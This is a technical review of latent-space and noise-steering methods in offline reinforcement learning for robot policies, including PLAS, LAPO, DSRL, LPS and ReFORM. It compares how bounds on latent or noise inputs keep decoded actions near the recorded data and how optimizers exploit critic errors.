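On the Hopper random data, the score rose from 10.5 to 13.3, which is still poor. This fits Zhou and colleagues' view that leaving the data can help when the data are poor. But untrained policies produce widely scattered actions, so a shift of 0.5 may often lead to an action like those already in the data. In that case, the same ε would take the policy far outside the medium data but hardly outside the random data.

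In the Walker2d medium row, allowing a shift of up to 0.1 raised the score by 22 points. The higher-scoring policy had more freedom to leave the data, which is a reason to doubt that reward is a good test of whether a policy is in distribution.

### When good actions are rare in the data

A decoder that reproduces the data faithfully can still be a poor basis for a policy. *LAPO* illustrates this with a small navigation problem. An agent faces an obstacle and earns 1 for passing it on the left, 10 for passing it on the right and nothing otherwise. In the recorded data, 9% of actions go right. Of 1,000 latents drawn from a PLAS model's prior, only 4% decoded to the right-hand action.

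The trained PLAS policy earned 1.00 on average, which is what it would earn by always going left. The better action, going right, was probably available within the latent bounds, since random latents reached it, but the policy did not find it. Ten random draws would have included at least one right-hand action about 34% of the time. One likely reason the policy missed it is that it learns by small gradient steps, and to get from left to right it would have to cross latents that decode to a collision, where the reward is zero. The zero reward that discourages a policy from settling in the gap can also keep it from reaching the better side.

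LAPO's remedy is to change what the decoder learns. Instead of freezing the decoder, it alternates between training the critic and training the decoder, and gives each recorded action a weight of 0.9 if the critic rates it better than the policy's average action in that state, or 0.1 if not. If these weights apply to the navigation data, the right-hand actions make up

$$\frac{0.09\times 0.9}{0.09\times 0.9+0.91\times 0.1}\approx 47\%$$

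of the weighted data. In the experiment, *LAPO* found that 45% of random latents decoded to the right-hand action, and the trained policy earned the maximum of 10.

Reweighting doesn't add new actions to the data, and every recorded action keeps some weight, so in principle the support stays the same. But the critic now influences the prior as well as the policy. If the critic overrates a bad recorded action, the decoder learns to produce that action more often, and limiting the latent doesn't prevent this.

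In three mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross, the original PLAS code averaged 5.7 and LAPO averaged 79.6. But LAPO is equivalent to PLAS when it gives all actions equal weight, and LAPO's code still averaged 68.8 in that form. Most of the difference on these mazes therefore came from details other than the weights, such as how the code scales the data. The weights mattered more on three Walker2d tasks with mixed recordings, where they raised the average from 44 to 72.

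Without its limit on the latent, LAPO performed much worse on all four tasks tested, so reweighting is no substitute for a bound.

### The shape of the box

In one dimension, the range from −2 to 2 contains 95.4% of the prior. A latent lies in the box only if every coordinate is within that range, so in d dimensions the box contains a fraction 0.954^d of the prior.

Each squared coordinate averages 1 under the prior, so the squared distance from the centre averages d and the typical distance is about √d. In high dimensions, distances vary by only about 0.7 around that value. At a corner of the box, every coordinate is 2 or −2, so the distance is 2√d, twice the typical one.

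| Latent dimensions | Prior draws inside the box | Typical distance | Distance to a corner | Prior draws at least as far out as a corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5 in 100 |
| 4 | 83% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 6 | 76% | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5 in 10,000 |
| 12 | 57% | 3.5 | 6.9 | 3 in 1 million |
| 50 | 10% | 7.1 | 14.1 | Fewer than 1 in 10¹⁹ |

BCQ and LAPO both use twice as many latent dimensions as action dimensions. By that rule, there would be 4 latent dimensions for the cloth robot, 6 for Hopper, and 12 for Walker2d and HalfCheetah. With 12 dimensions, the box wrongly excludes 43% of ordinary draws from the prior, mostly because a single coordinate is slightly too large. It also admits corners that would almost never have come up in the decoder's training.

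Maximising the critic's value can push a policy's latent actions toward the corners of the box. If the critic's value for the decoded action rises or falls steadily along each latent dimension, that value is highest at a corner, as it is for any linear function. Real decoders and critics are not linear across the whole box, so this is only a tendency. Zhou and colleagues report scores for different limits, but not where in the box the latents ended up.

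With a limit of c, the corners of the allowed range are c times as far from the centre as a typical prior draw. Zhou and colleagues tried limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. A limit of 2 worked well on most datasets, but 0.5 was best for Hopper medium-replay and HalfCheetah medium-expert. At 0.5, even the corners are only half as far out as a typical draw, and in 12 dimensions only about 1 prior draw in 100,000 falls inside the range. BCQ uses the same range, clipping each coordinate of its random draws to between −0.5 and 0.5.

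A small box protects against extreme latents but not against those that lie between clusters, so the centre of a latent space is not automatically safe. If the thin line in the two-cluster test ran through the centre, parallel to one side of the box, shrinking the limit from 2 to 0.5 would raise the gap's share of the permitted prior draws from about 0.4% to 1%.

There is also no obvious way to choose the limit from the recordings alone. Zhou and colleagues compared limits by running the resulting policies in the simulator. For the maze, hand and kitchen tasks, they tried three limits and reported the best result. Doing the same on a physical robot would mean running several possibly unsafe policies to find out which limit is safe.

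### A bound that the decoder trains with

Akimov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this choice in *Let Offline RL Flow*. Their method, Conservative Normalizing Flows, replaces the variational autoencoder with a normalizing flow, whose decoder is invertible.

They first showed that invertibility alone does not keep a flow's outputs in distribution. They trained a flow with a standard normal prior on points from two interlocking half-circles. It reproduced the shape well from latents sampled from the prior, but as they multiplied the latents by larger factors, more of the decoded points fell outside the half-circles. They report that in early experiments, policies optimised for higher values also produced increasingly large latents.

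On the HalfCheetah data, a policy with no bound on its normal latents did much worse than one in a bounded space. Akimov and colleagues then tested limits of different sizes on three Walker2d datasets:

| Walker2d dataset | Best limit for normal latents |
|---|---|
| Medium | 3, by a small margin |
| Medium-replay | 2 |
| Medium-expert | 1 |

The robot and the method are the same, so the best limit depends on the data. The order makes some sense, since a tighter limit keeps the policy closer to the prior's most common actions, and half of the medium-expert data come from an expert.

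For their own solution, the researchers add a tanh function at the latent end of the flow and train it with a uniform prior between −1 and 1 in each dimension. The policy can then use the whole latent space with no separate limit to tune. This version scored higher than the best clipped version on all three datasets, though only slightly on the medium data. Each result averages three training runs, and the comparison reused settings the researchers had chosen for the uniform version.

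A policy in this space can still produce actions outside the training distribution, although Akimov and colleagues argue that it should be unable to. An invertible decoder made from standard flow layers has a latent inside the cube for every possible action, including actions that nobody recorded. With a uniform prior, the share of the cube that decodes to some set of actions equals the probability that the model assigns to that set. If the model assigns unsupported actions a total probability of 0.4%, their latents fill 0.4% of the cube, and a policy can still choose them every time.

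The cube also barely limits what enters the rest of the decoder. The policy produces an unbounded number u and applies tanh to fit it into the cube, but the decoder first inverts the tanh, which restores u. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic caps u at about 9, far beyond any limit that Zhou and colleagues tried.

Part of the improvement may come from training the decoder on large inputs more often. Inverting the tanh turns a uniform latent into a draw from a logistic distribution, which exceeds 5 in absolute value about 160 times as often as a draw from a standard normal. The experiments don't test this explanation.

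### What a decoder does far from its training inputs

Without a bound, a policy can give the decoder a latent much larger than any it saw in training. For simple networks, the effect on the output is known fairly precisely. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that once the input leaves the training range, the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly becomes a straight line along any direction from the origin.

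Action decoders usually squash their final output to fit the robot's limits. If the straight line slopes at all, a large enough latent pushes the squashed action towards one of those limits, such as full force in one direction. Offline critics tend to overrate such extreme actions, as they did on the four datasets described at the start. An unbounded latent therefore lets the policy reach the actions the critic is most likely to be wrong about.

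Smoother units such as GELU, a common alternative to ReLU, don't necessarily help. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a GELU network and found that its output diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit keeps growing on one side and flattens out on the other.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found what looks like the opposite. Across eight datasets of images and text, predictions moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input, which for a network trained on squared error is the average label. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, so its fixed bias terms dominated the output.

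The two findings are about different kinds of unfamiliar input. Scaling up a latent increases its magnitude without changing its direction. Blurred photographs and sketches differ from the training images in content, but their pixel values stay in the usual range. Kang and colleagues also limit their claim to high-dimensional inputs, whereas an action decoder's latent may have only 4 or 12 dimensions. Their result is probably more relevant to the state, which can include a camera image. In an unfamiliar scene, the decoder might drift towards the average recorded action regardless of the latent. That may be harmless for some tasks, but not where some recordings pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, because the average action could lead straight into it.

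Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. In one, they used the gradient of a digit classifier to alter its input images so that it made mistakes. The altered images were further from the training data, but they produced stronger internal signals and predictions further from the constant. A latent policy also learns by following gradients back through a network to its input. This is more like the attack than like random blurring, so a designer can't count on the decoder to produce cautious outputs when the policy searches for high values.

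### Limits that follow the state

*Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Alles, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues, 2024) lets the permitted range vary with the state. Its method, C-LAP, keeps each latent dimension within c standard deviations of the mean of a state-dependent prior, which is essentially the barrier later used for the tennis policy. C-LAP also learns to predict how states change and trains its policy on short predicted sequences, usually five steps long, so the policy can encounter states that were never recorded. Alles and colleagues argue that keeping the actions within the data makes such states hard to reach.

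On four Walker2d datasets, changing the limit c between 0.5 and 3 made little difference, except with the varied medium-replay data. At c = 10, or with no limit, training collapsed. Without the limit, the value estimates rose far above the values in the data, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors and not merely failing to learn. C-LAP uses 12 latent dimensions, so even at c = 3 the corners of the allowed range are three times as far from the centre as a typical sample from the prior. Either the decoder handled such latents well or the policy rarely used them.

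Alles and colleagues came closest to checking the actions directly. For each step of one recorded run of an expert Hopper, they found the 20 most similar observations in the dataset. They compared the recorded actions with actions decoded from random draws from the prior, and cite the result as support for their claim that the actions stay within the data. However, they tested actions from the prior, not from the trained policy, which chooses its latents to maximize value. They also summarized both sets of actions with normal distributions, which would hide a gap between two clusters.

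### One method, several scores

Later papers often compare themselves with PLAS, and its scores vary widely between them. Zhou and colleagues used an early release of D4RL, while the later researchers ran PLAS again on a revised release known as v2:

| Dataset | Zhou and colleagues, early release | Akimov and colleagues, v2 | Alles and colleagues, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium | 44.6 | 71.2 | 79.4 |
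| Walker2d, medium-replay | 30.2 | 2.7 | 67.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 89.6 | 108.1 | 109.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 32.9 | 52.9 | 57.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 27.9 | 3.2 | 49.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.0 | 106.5 | 55.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 39.3 | 43.8 | 44.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 43.9 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 96.6 | 86.6 | 82.5 |

Dataset versions explain only part of this, because the two v2 columns still differ by 65 points on one dataset. Akimov and colleagues report an average of 81.9 for their own method on these nine datasets and 57.8 for PLAS, a lead of 24 points. The lead would be 17 points if they had used the PLAS average of 65.3 that Alles and colleagues obtained.

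Alles and colleagues report that in the re-runs, PLAS's value estimates were stable only on the Walker2d expert data. They collapsed on the other three Walker2d datasets, including medium-expert, where Zhou and colleagues had found the critic accurate. The policy still scored 109.4 on medium-expert, so a policy can score well even when its critic is unreliable.

The early release also contained an error. Zhou and colleagues found that its Hopper medium-expert dataset combined medium-replay and expert recordings. BCQ scored 110.9 on that mixture and 62.7 on a correct version they assembled, while PLAS scored 111.0 on both.

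For the ant mazes, the tasks with the four-legged robot, Alles and colleagues list PLAS's published average rewards (0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.0) as if they were normalized scores. The normalized scores that Zhou and colleagues published for PLAS were 70.7, 45.3, 16.0 and 0.7, against 81.3, 75.0, 77.5 and 45.0 for C-LAP. C-LAP still leads on all four mazes, but its margin on the simplest is about 11 points instead of 81.

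## Steering diffusion and flow policies through their input noise

The offline methods above trained small decoders, mostly on simulated data. Many current robots run much larger diffusion or flow policies, such as π0, a general-purpose policy with 3.3 billion parameters. Improving such a model by trial and error is difficult, partly because the training signal has to pass back through every denoising step. Noise steering avoids this by leaving the model frozen and choosing the noise it starts from. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, DSRL.

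### How DSRL chooses the noise

Some diffusion policies add fresh randomness at every denoising step. DSRL needs a policy whose only randomness is the starting noise, so that the state and the noise together determine the action. A learning algorithm can then treat the frozen policy as part of the robot. The algorithm picks a noise vector w, the policy turns w into movements, and the algorithm receives a reward. It doesn't need the policy's weights, so it could even steer a proprietary policy through an online interface.

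The simplest version applies a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, directly to the noise. This wastes experience, because many noise vectors can decode to nearly the same action and the critic has to learn the value of each one separately. It also can't learn from ordinary recordings, which contain actions but not the noise that would have produced them. A second version, called noise aliasing, solves both problems with two critics:

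1. Train an action critic Q(s, a) on recorded or newly collected actions, as in ordinary Q-learning.
2. Draw random noise from a standard normal, decode it in a stored state, and train a noise critic Q(s, w) to match the action critic's value for the decoded action.
3. Train the noise policy to output whatever noise the noise critic rates highest.
4. If the robot can practise, carry out the decoded action, store the result and repeat.

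On one simulated assembly task, noise aliasing needed about half as many samples as the simple version, but it adds a second critic that the policy can exploit. Step 2 trains the noise critic only on draws from the prior, while step 3 can evaluate it on any noise the policy can output. If that includes very long vectors, the noise critic must extrapolate, just as an action critic does for unrecorded actions.

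### The limit on the noise

Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that offline DSRL needs no explicit penalty because standard training ensures that a diffusion policy outputs only in-distribution actions, whatever the noise, so the noise policy can search freely. They are more cautious in their appendix, where they note that the frozen policy was rarely trained on noise that is unlikely under a Gaussian and may behave unreliably on it. They therefore keep each coordinate of the noise between −b and b, and recommend a b of 1 to 3 when the robot can practise and 0.5 to 1.5 when it can't.

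They tuned b, which they call the degree of conservatism, separately for each of the ten offline tasks in their main comparison. This parameter serves much the same purpose as the penalty weight that latent steering was supposed to make unnecessary.

| Offline task | Limit b | Frozen policy alone | DSRL | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, large | 1.25 | 0% | 40% | 91% |
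| Ant maze, giant | 1.25 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Humanoid maze, medium | 0.5 | 0% | 34% | 69% |
| Humanoid maze, large | 0.75 | 0% | 10% | 7% |
| Ant football | 0.75 | 0% | 28% | 39% |
| One cube | 0.5 | 3% | 93% | 97% |
| Two cubes | 1.5 | 0% | 53% | 36% |
| Drawer, window and cube scene | 0.75 | 0% | 88% | 76% |
| 3×3 button puzzle | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| 4×4 button puzzle | 0.5 | 0% | 37% | 26% |

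DSRL had the highest average on four of the ten tasks, though it used ten critics and the other methods used two.

Setting b to 0.5 on four tasks capped the noise at half its typical length, so the frozen policy worked from much shorter noise than it usually saw in training. It still solved the one-cube task 93% of the time. Decoders tolerate short noise better than overlong noise, perhaps because short noise lies among the training draws rather than beyond them.

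In a simulated task of moving a can, DSRL restricted each of 28 noise dimensions to between -1.5 and 1.5 (b = 1.5). Only about 2% of draws from the prior fall inside this box.

### Results with practice

When simulated arms and running robots could practise, DSRL needed at least 5 to 10 times fewer samples than other ways of improving a diffusion policy. On a simulated pick-and-place task, it raised π0's success rate from about 20% to nearly 100% within 10,000 samples.

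DSRL also worked on physical robots. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on 10 demonstrations of putting a cube in a bowl, and it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. After about 40 practice episodes with DSRL, it succeeded in 9 of 10. An established method that learned from the same demonstrations without a frozen policy never succeeded, even when a person stepped in to correct it. When DSRL was applied to π0, the robot switched on a toaster in 18 of 20 attempts after 80 practice episodes, up from 5, and put a spoon on a plate in 19 of 20 after 65 episodes, up from 15.

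Gains this large mean the steered policy no longer behaves like the frozen one. In the one-cube task, success rose from 3% to 93%, which by the data-processing inequality requires a KL divergence of at least 3.0 nats between the two policies' distributions over episodes. The important question is whether the new behaviour still resembles the demonstrations.

### Comparing steered behaviour with the original

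The most direct comparison for DSRL comes from *OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026), which proposes retraining the whole policy instead of steering it. The paper plots 50 attempts per method at pushing a T-shaped block onto a target. DSRL's paths stayed close to those of the original imitation policy, while the fully retrained policy took larger steps that went beyond the demonstrations. This supports the idea that steering keeps behaviour near the data, but the comparison was visual, and its reference was the imitation policy, which is only a model of the demonstrations.

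The same study found a drawback to staying close to the prior. DSRL did poorly on high-precision tasks and on those where the original policy was weak, and on some its performance collapsed despite heavy tuning. This may be partly because the study used flow policies, which the researchers suspect are less suited to DSRL than diffusion policies are.

DSRL can also reduce the variety of a policy's actions. In *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, Simsir and Oguz (2026) built a toy task with four equally good goals. The frozen policy reached all four, but DSRL soon went to only one. On a simulated hand that turns a pen, DSRL's actions also had lower entropy, a measure of their spread, than the frozen policy's. Low variety is not a sign that a policy has left the data, since a policy that always repeats one recorded action stays within the data but has no variety.

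### Longer and longer latents

Im and colleagues removed the noise critic altogether. Their method, Latent Policy Steering or LPS, uses a flow model called MeanFlow, which learns the average velocity along the whole path from noise to action and can therefore produce an action in one step. A single step is easy to differentiate, so the action critic's gradient can pass straight back to the latent z:

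$$\nabla_z\, Q\big(s,\pi_\beta(s,z)\big) = \left(\frac{\partial \pi_\beta(s,z)}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

Here π_β is the one-step policy that decodes z into the action a. Zhou and colleagues did the same with the decoder of a variational autoencoder. Im and colleagues found that passing the gradient back through ten steps of an ordinary flow model worked less well, and that generating the action in one step with that model was worse still.

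They then varied the shape of the latent space. With a standard normal prior, the latents that the policy chose grew longer as training went on, and success almost disappeared. With prior and policy both on a sphere of radius √d, the length could not change and training was stable. Each figure below averages five versions of a task and three training runs:

| Task | LPS, Gaussian | LPS, sphere | DSRL, Gaussian | DSRL, sphere |
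|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 0% | 99% | 0% | 97% |
| Two cubes | 0% | 64% | 0% | 56% |
| Scene | 0% | 96% | 0% | 96% |
| 3×3 puzzle | 14% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 4×4 puzzle | 3% | 27% | 0% | 27% |

This is unusually clear evidence of exploitation. The same kind of one-step policy solved the one-cube task about 10% of the time with random noise. Steering it under the Gaussian prior reduced this to zero, so the noise the optimizer selected was worse than random noise. The sphere made almost no difference to the unsteered policies, which suggests that it helped by constraining the optimizer rather than by improving the decoder.

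A Gaussian prior can work if something else limits the latent. Wagenmaker and colleagues, who limited it with tuned boxes, reached 93%, 53% and 37% on versions of the one-cube, two-cube and 4×4 tasks, where the Gaussian DSRL in this comparison scored zero. The two studies differ in other details, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap.

Im and colleagues also tried a normal prior truncated to between −2 and 2, with a tanh function keeping the policy in the same range. Performance again fell well below that of the sphere, and the policy often got stuck near the boundary. The decoder had trained on the same box that the policy searched, so matching the two regions was not enough. The tanh may be part of the problem. When the policy's raw output is 3, the latent is 1.99, and changing the output moves the latent only about 1% as much as it would at the centre. A policy that drifts to the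 edge under a misleading critic then receives almost no signal to bring it back, which would hurt learning even if the decoder handled the edge perfectly.

Simsir and Oguz saw the same growth in length during online practice, along with a fall in the success rate. They ran DSRL on HalfCheetah with a very loose limit, which allowed noise vectors up to 100 long, about 20 times the typical length. The experiment is weak evidence about DSRL as published, which limited each coordinate to 1.5 on that task, but it does confirm that the limit matters. It also shows that practice does not necessarily correct the problem, even though the robot can find out that an overrated action is bad.

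Their own method keeps the random noise ε and learns a shift to add to it:

$$w = \epsilon + \Delta(s,\epsilon)$$

An adjustable penalty, much like the one in SPiRL, keeps the average squared size of the shift near a target δ. Simsir and Oguz usually set δ to 0.35, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.18 nats under Eyring and colleagues' approximation. On a physical arm, the method raised the number of successful cube placements from 18 to 33 out of 40, and of successful mug hangings from 11 to 17 out of 20. Without the penalty and the separate bound on the noise, the policy drifted to extreme noise values and learned unreliably.

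Even a KL divergence of 0.18 nats would let a policy put about 8% of its actions into a gap like the one in the two-cluster test, where random noise put 0.38%. The approximation also underestimates the divergence when a policy loses variety. A shift of −ε in one dimension removes all randomness there and makes the true KL divergence infinite, but the average squared size of the shift is only 1. The penalty applies to an average over states, so a δ of 0.35 would allow this shift in 35% of them.

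### Misleading gradients from a noise critic

Im and colleagues describe a second failure, which has a different cause. They tested LPS and DSRL on a physical arm, training offline from 50 demonstrations per task. In 20 attempts at plugging in a light bulb, DSRL never succeeded, LPS succeeded 7 times, and the two imitation policies without steering succeeded 1 and 3 times.

Norm growth can't explain this, because the DSRL in this comparison already used the sphere. Im and colleagues blame the noise critic. Training makes its values match those of the action critic, but the policy follows its slope, and two functions can have similar values and very different slopes. Suppose that along one latent dimension the noise critic's error is

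$$0.01\,\sin(100\,z)$$

Although the value is never wrong by more than 0.01, its slope can be wrong by as much as 1. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Im and colleagues found that the two gradients pointed in quite different directions near the sharp edges of the data.

Nobody made that comparison on the bulb task, so the explanation there is plausible but unproven. DSRL and LPS also used different base policies, and 0 successes out of 20 is not clearly worse than 3. In the simulated tasks above, how the latent was limited mattered far more than how the critic's gradient reached it. Moving DSRL from the Gaussian to the sphere gained between 27 and 100 percentage points, while replacing the noise critic with a direct gradient, with both methods on the sphere, gained at most 8.

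LPS removes only one of the two critics. If the action critic overestimates the value of an action that the decoder can produce, an accurate gradient will lead the policy to that action more efficiently.

### Latents of normal length

A policy on a sphere can still choose a direction that decodes badly. In the two-cluster test, if the line of latents that decode into the gap runs through the centre, it crosses the circle of typical radius in two short arcs, which together make up about 0.2% of the circle. A policy on the circle can stay in either arc. Adding dimensions doesn't remove the problem, because a sphere is connected and a continuous decoder still fills the gap.

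A latent can also have a normal length but a very abnormal structure, as in DSRL's work with π0. In the simulated tasks, π0 plans 50 steps at a time with 32 numbers per step, so its noise has 1,600 dimensions. Training in that many dimensions was difficult, so Wagenmaker and colleagues had the noise policy choose 32 numbers and repeated them for all 50 steps.

A vector of 32 numbers with the typical length for 32 dimensions, about 5.7, has length 40 when repeated 50 times. That is exactly √1,600, so the repeated vector lies on the sphere. But π0 was trained on noise that was independent from step to step. When such noise is averaged over 50 steps, each of the 32 averages is usually within about 0.14 of zero. Repeating the noise makes each average equal to the repeated number, typically around 1 in size, which is about seven times too large in all 32 dimensions.

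Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) object in *You've Got a Golden Ticket* that repeated noise differs from the noise used in training and does not vary over time. *HAF* (2026), which steers humanoid robots, instead searches a compressed description of how the noise changes over time.

Still, repeating the noise raised π0's success rate from about 20% to nearly 100%. A strict KL limit would have ruled this out, because independent noise samples have zero probability of being identical. A test of whether the latent looks normal can therefore reject noise that decodes to useful actions and accept noise that decodes to bad ones.

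### One noise vector for a whole task

Patil, Biza and colleagues give the frozen policy the same noise vector at every decision instead of using a noise policy. They call a vector a golden ticket if it works better than fresh random noise. Their simplest search draws vectors from the prior, tries each from several starting positions and keeps the best. A more elaborate search repeatedly focuses its sampling around the vectors that did well.

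The searches found golden tickets for 46 of 51 tasks. On the simulated can task, success rose from 42.8% to 95.0%. Some searches used up to 5,000 vectors and 100 trials of each. But success still rose by 20 percentage points in a smaller search over seven simulated tasks, which used fewer than 100 vectors on average.

A ticket from the simple search is an ordinary draw from the prior, so unlike π0's repeated noise, it varies normally within each plan. The frozen policy also cannot detect that the same vector was used a moment earlier. Each input is therefore as typical as the inputs in training and would pass any reasonable test of a single latent.

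The tickets nevertheless differ widely in how well they work. In one experiment, a physical arm picked up a cube 80% of the time with fresh noise. The researchers tried six random vectors, and the arm succeeded in 98% of 50 further attempts with the best one but in only 4% of 50 with another. Whether a latent is a good choice also depends heavily on the situation. In ten simulated tasks that shared one policy, a single vector succeeded every time on two tasks and never on four others, although fresh noise succeeded 52% to 86% of the time on those four.

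Success rates don't show whether failed actions differed from the demonstrated ones, since an arm that misses a cube by a centimetre may move almost exactly as a demonstrator did. Such differences are easier to see in a simulated obstacle course, where the demonstrations contained two kinds of route past three rows of obstacles. When Patil, Biza and colleagues tested 300 constant noise vectors, most of the successful runs followed demonstrated routes, but a few took one that no demonstration had taken. When DSRL was rewarded for one of the demonstrated routes, it settled on that route.

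The new route may consist of individually familiar movements in an unfamiliar order, so it doesn't prove that any single action was out of distribution. But the behaviour as a whole was new, and it came from noise drawn straight from the prior. Patil, Biza and colleagues note that a ticket can bring out only what the frozen policy can already do, which evidently includes things its demonstrators never did. They also point out that anyone can rescore the stored runs under a different reward. Rescoring them with a reward that favoured the undemonstrated route would select those few vectors, and the robot would then use one of them at every decision.

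## ReFORM and LASER, which bound the noise by construction

In DSRL, the decoder trains on Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, so the designer has to pick a box in which the policy may search. ReFORM, by Zhang and colleagues, removes that choice. Its decoder trains on noise from a ball, and the policy can use any noise in that ball, but only that noise.

### One flow choosing noise for another

ReFORM trains four networks side by side:

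1. A decoder flow learns to imitate the recorded actions, starting from noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius l.
2. A one-step network learns to copy the decoder's output, because sending gradients back through the decoder's ten steps is slow.
3. A critic learns the value of actions from the recorded rewards.
4. A second flow, the noise generator, starts from a random point in the ball and moves it in ten steps to a new point, which becomes the noise for the decoder. Training adjusts this flow to raise the critic's value for the resulting action.

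Because the noise generator is a flow, it can favour two separate regions of noise in the same state, which a single Gaussian can't do. Without a correction, it could also carry the noise out of the ball. Suppose the noise is at z and the next step would take it to ẑ. If ẑ is inside the ball, ReFORM keeps it. If not, ReFORM subtracts the outward part of the step, which leaves

$$z_{\text{new}} = \langle z, n\rangle\, n$$

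where n is the direction from the centre to ẑ, and ⟨z, n⟩ measures how far z already lay in that direction.

The radius l needs no tuning. Zhang and colleagues set it to √d for actions with d dimensions that each run from −1 to 1, because that is the radius of the smallest ball containing every action. On noisy recordings of the one-cube task, radii from a quarter of this value to four times it gave similar results. This is expected because changing the radius rescales the decoder's training noise and the policy's permitted noise together.

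### What the two theorems prove

By Theorem 1, noise that starts inside the ball stays inside at every step. The corrected point is the projection of z onto a line through the centre, so it is never farther from the centre than z.

By Theorem 2, the trained policy's actions stay within the support of the imitation policy, which is the decoder fed with uniform noise from the ball. This follows directly from Theorem 1, because the trained policy's noise also comes from the ball and so can only decode to actions within that support. The theorem is informative because the ball is bounded; the same statement about Gaussian noise would rule nothing out.

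Zhang and colleagues write that Theorem 2 "provably avoids OOD [out-of-distribution] actions". But the proof uses no property of the recorded data, and the imitation policy's support only approximates the behaviour policy's. They list this as a limitation, writing that the method "inherits any potential OOD errors made by the BC [behaviour cloning] model itself".

The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the policy takes actions that are rare under the prior, because a support constraint lets the policy redistribute its probability within the ball in any way. In the two-cluster test, by contrast, a KL budget of 2 nats capped the share of actions in the gap at 48%. The freedom to redistribute is deliberate, but it also lets the policy make the decoder's rare mistakes more often.

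Theorem 2 also leaves a gap because it covers the decoder flow, while the critic's training targets use actions from the one-step copy. The copy trains on uniform noise to minimise average squared error, so a large error in a small part of the ball barely affects its training. A noise generator guided by the critic could still concentrate its noise there.

### A ball decodes to one connected region

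A ball is connected, so a continuous decoder that can produce two separate kinds of action also produces actions between them, as in the two-cluster test. The region that Theorem 2 covers therefore includes these in-between actions.

*Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) describes these bridges in flow models of physical systems, where they can represent forbidden states, such as a particle inside a barrier it cannot enter.

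Suppose there is one action dimension, the recorded actions lie between −1 and −0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, and the noise is uniform from −1 to 1. If the decoder's steepness is at most 100, crossing the gap of width 1 between the recorded actions takes a stretch of noise at least 0.01 long. The noise interval is 2 long, so at least 0.5% of the noise forms a bridge that decodes into the gap. ReFORM's bound lets the policy choose noise from this bridge at every decision.

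This still holds when the flow is computed in ten discrete steps. The decoder may then be slightly non-invertible, but it remains continuous, and the argument requires only continuity.

### Clean and noisy recordings

Zhang and colleagues tested ReFORM on OGBench, a public benchmark for offline learning. They used four simulated environments: a large ant maze, one cube, two cubes, and a scene with a drawer, a window and a cube. Each has five tasks and two datasets, which gives 40 combinations. An expert policy produced the clean datasets, and a poor, highly random policy produced the noisy ones. ReFORM used the same settings throughout.

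Its main rivals were DSRL and FQL, which trains a policy to raise the critic's value while penalizing its Wasserstein distance from an imitation policy. A third, IFQL, draws several actions from an imitation policy and takes the one that the critic rates highest. Scores run from 0 for the lowest return that any method reached on a task to 100 for the highest. Averaging the published scores over 20 tasks gives:

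| Method | Clean recordings | Noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| ReFORM | 83 | 78 |
| DSRL, limits tuned on clean data | 70 | 36 |
| FQL, penalty tuned on clean data | 66 | 33 |
| FQL, one tenth of that penalty | 26 | 70 |
| IFQL | 28 | 39 |

The two FQL rows show why a penalty weight is hard to choose. The stronger weight suited the expert's recordings but kept the policy too close to the poor ones. The weight that suited the poor recordings was far too weak for the expert's.

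DSRL scored higher than ReFORM in the clean ant maze (82 against 71), in the clean scene (91 against 83) and with two cubes on noisy data (80 against 60). Zhang and colleagues note that ReFORM learns more slowly from expert recordings because nothing pulls it towards the expert. On 12 tasks from the older D4RL collection, where they did not test DSRL, ReFORM averaged 71 and the tuned version of FQL averaged 72.

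### Is a noise limit a penalty weight?

Zhang and colleagues argue that DSRL's limit on the noise is a regularization weight in another form, since it controls how likely the chosen noise is under the imitation policy. The Gaussian's formula bears this out. In d dimensions, the least likely noise that a limit of b permits has a density of

$$e^{-d b^2/2}$$

relative to the most likely. With five dimensions, a limit of 0.5 keeps the density above 54% of its peak, while a limit of 1.5 allows it to fall to 0.4%. Turning b down therefore holds the policy to more typical noise, much as turning a penalty up would.

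A penalty is only roughly comparable to a box, because it lets the policy choose unlikely noise when the critic's value estimate is high enough, whereas a box never allows noise outside its bounds. Likely noise also need not decode to a likely action, because the decoder stretches some regions of noise and compresses others. In practice, though, the designer has to tune either constraint for each dataset.

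DSRL's drop in performance on the noisy recordings, where Zhang and colleagues kept the limits tuned on clean data, fits this argument. A later comparison, described below, makes this evidence look less decisive.

### Changing ReFORM's parts

The ablations used the one-cube task with noisy recordings. When Zhang and colleagues gave both flows unbounded Gaussian noise and dropped the correction, the policy learned nothing. They attribute this to severe out-of-distribution errors.

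They then kept the Gaussian for the decoder but confined the noise generator to a ball holding 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the Gaussian's probability. Performance depended strongly on the ball's size, and even the best size did worse than ReFORM. So a hard bound was not enough by itself. As in Akimov and colleagues' experiments with normalizing flows, it worked best when the decoder had trained on exactly the region that the policy searched.

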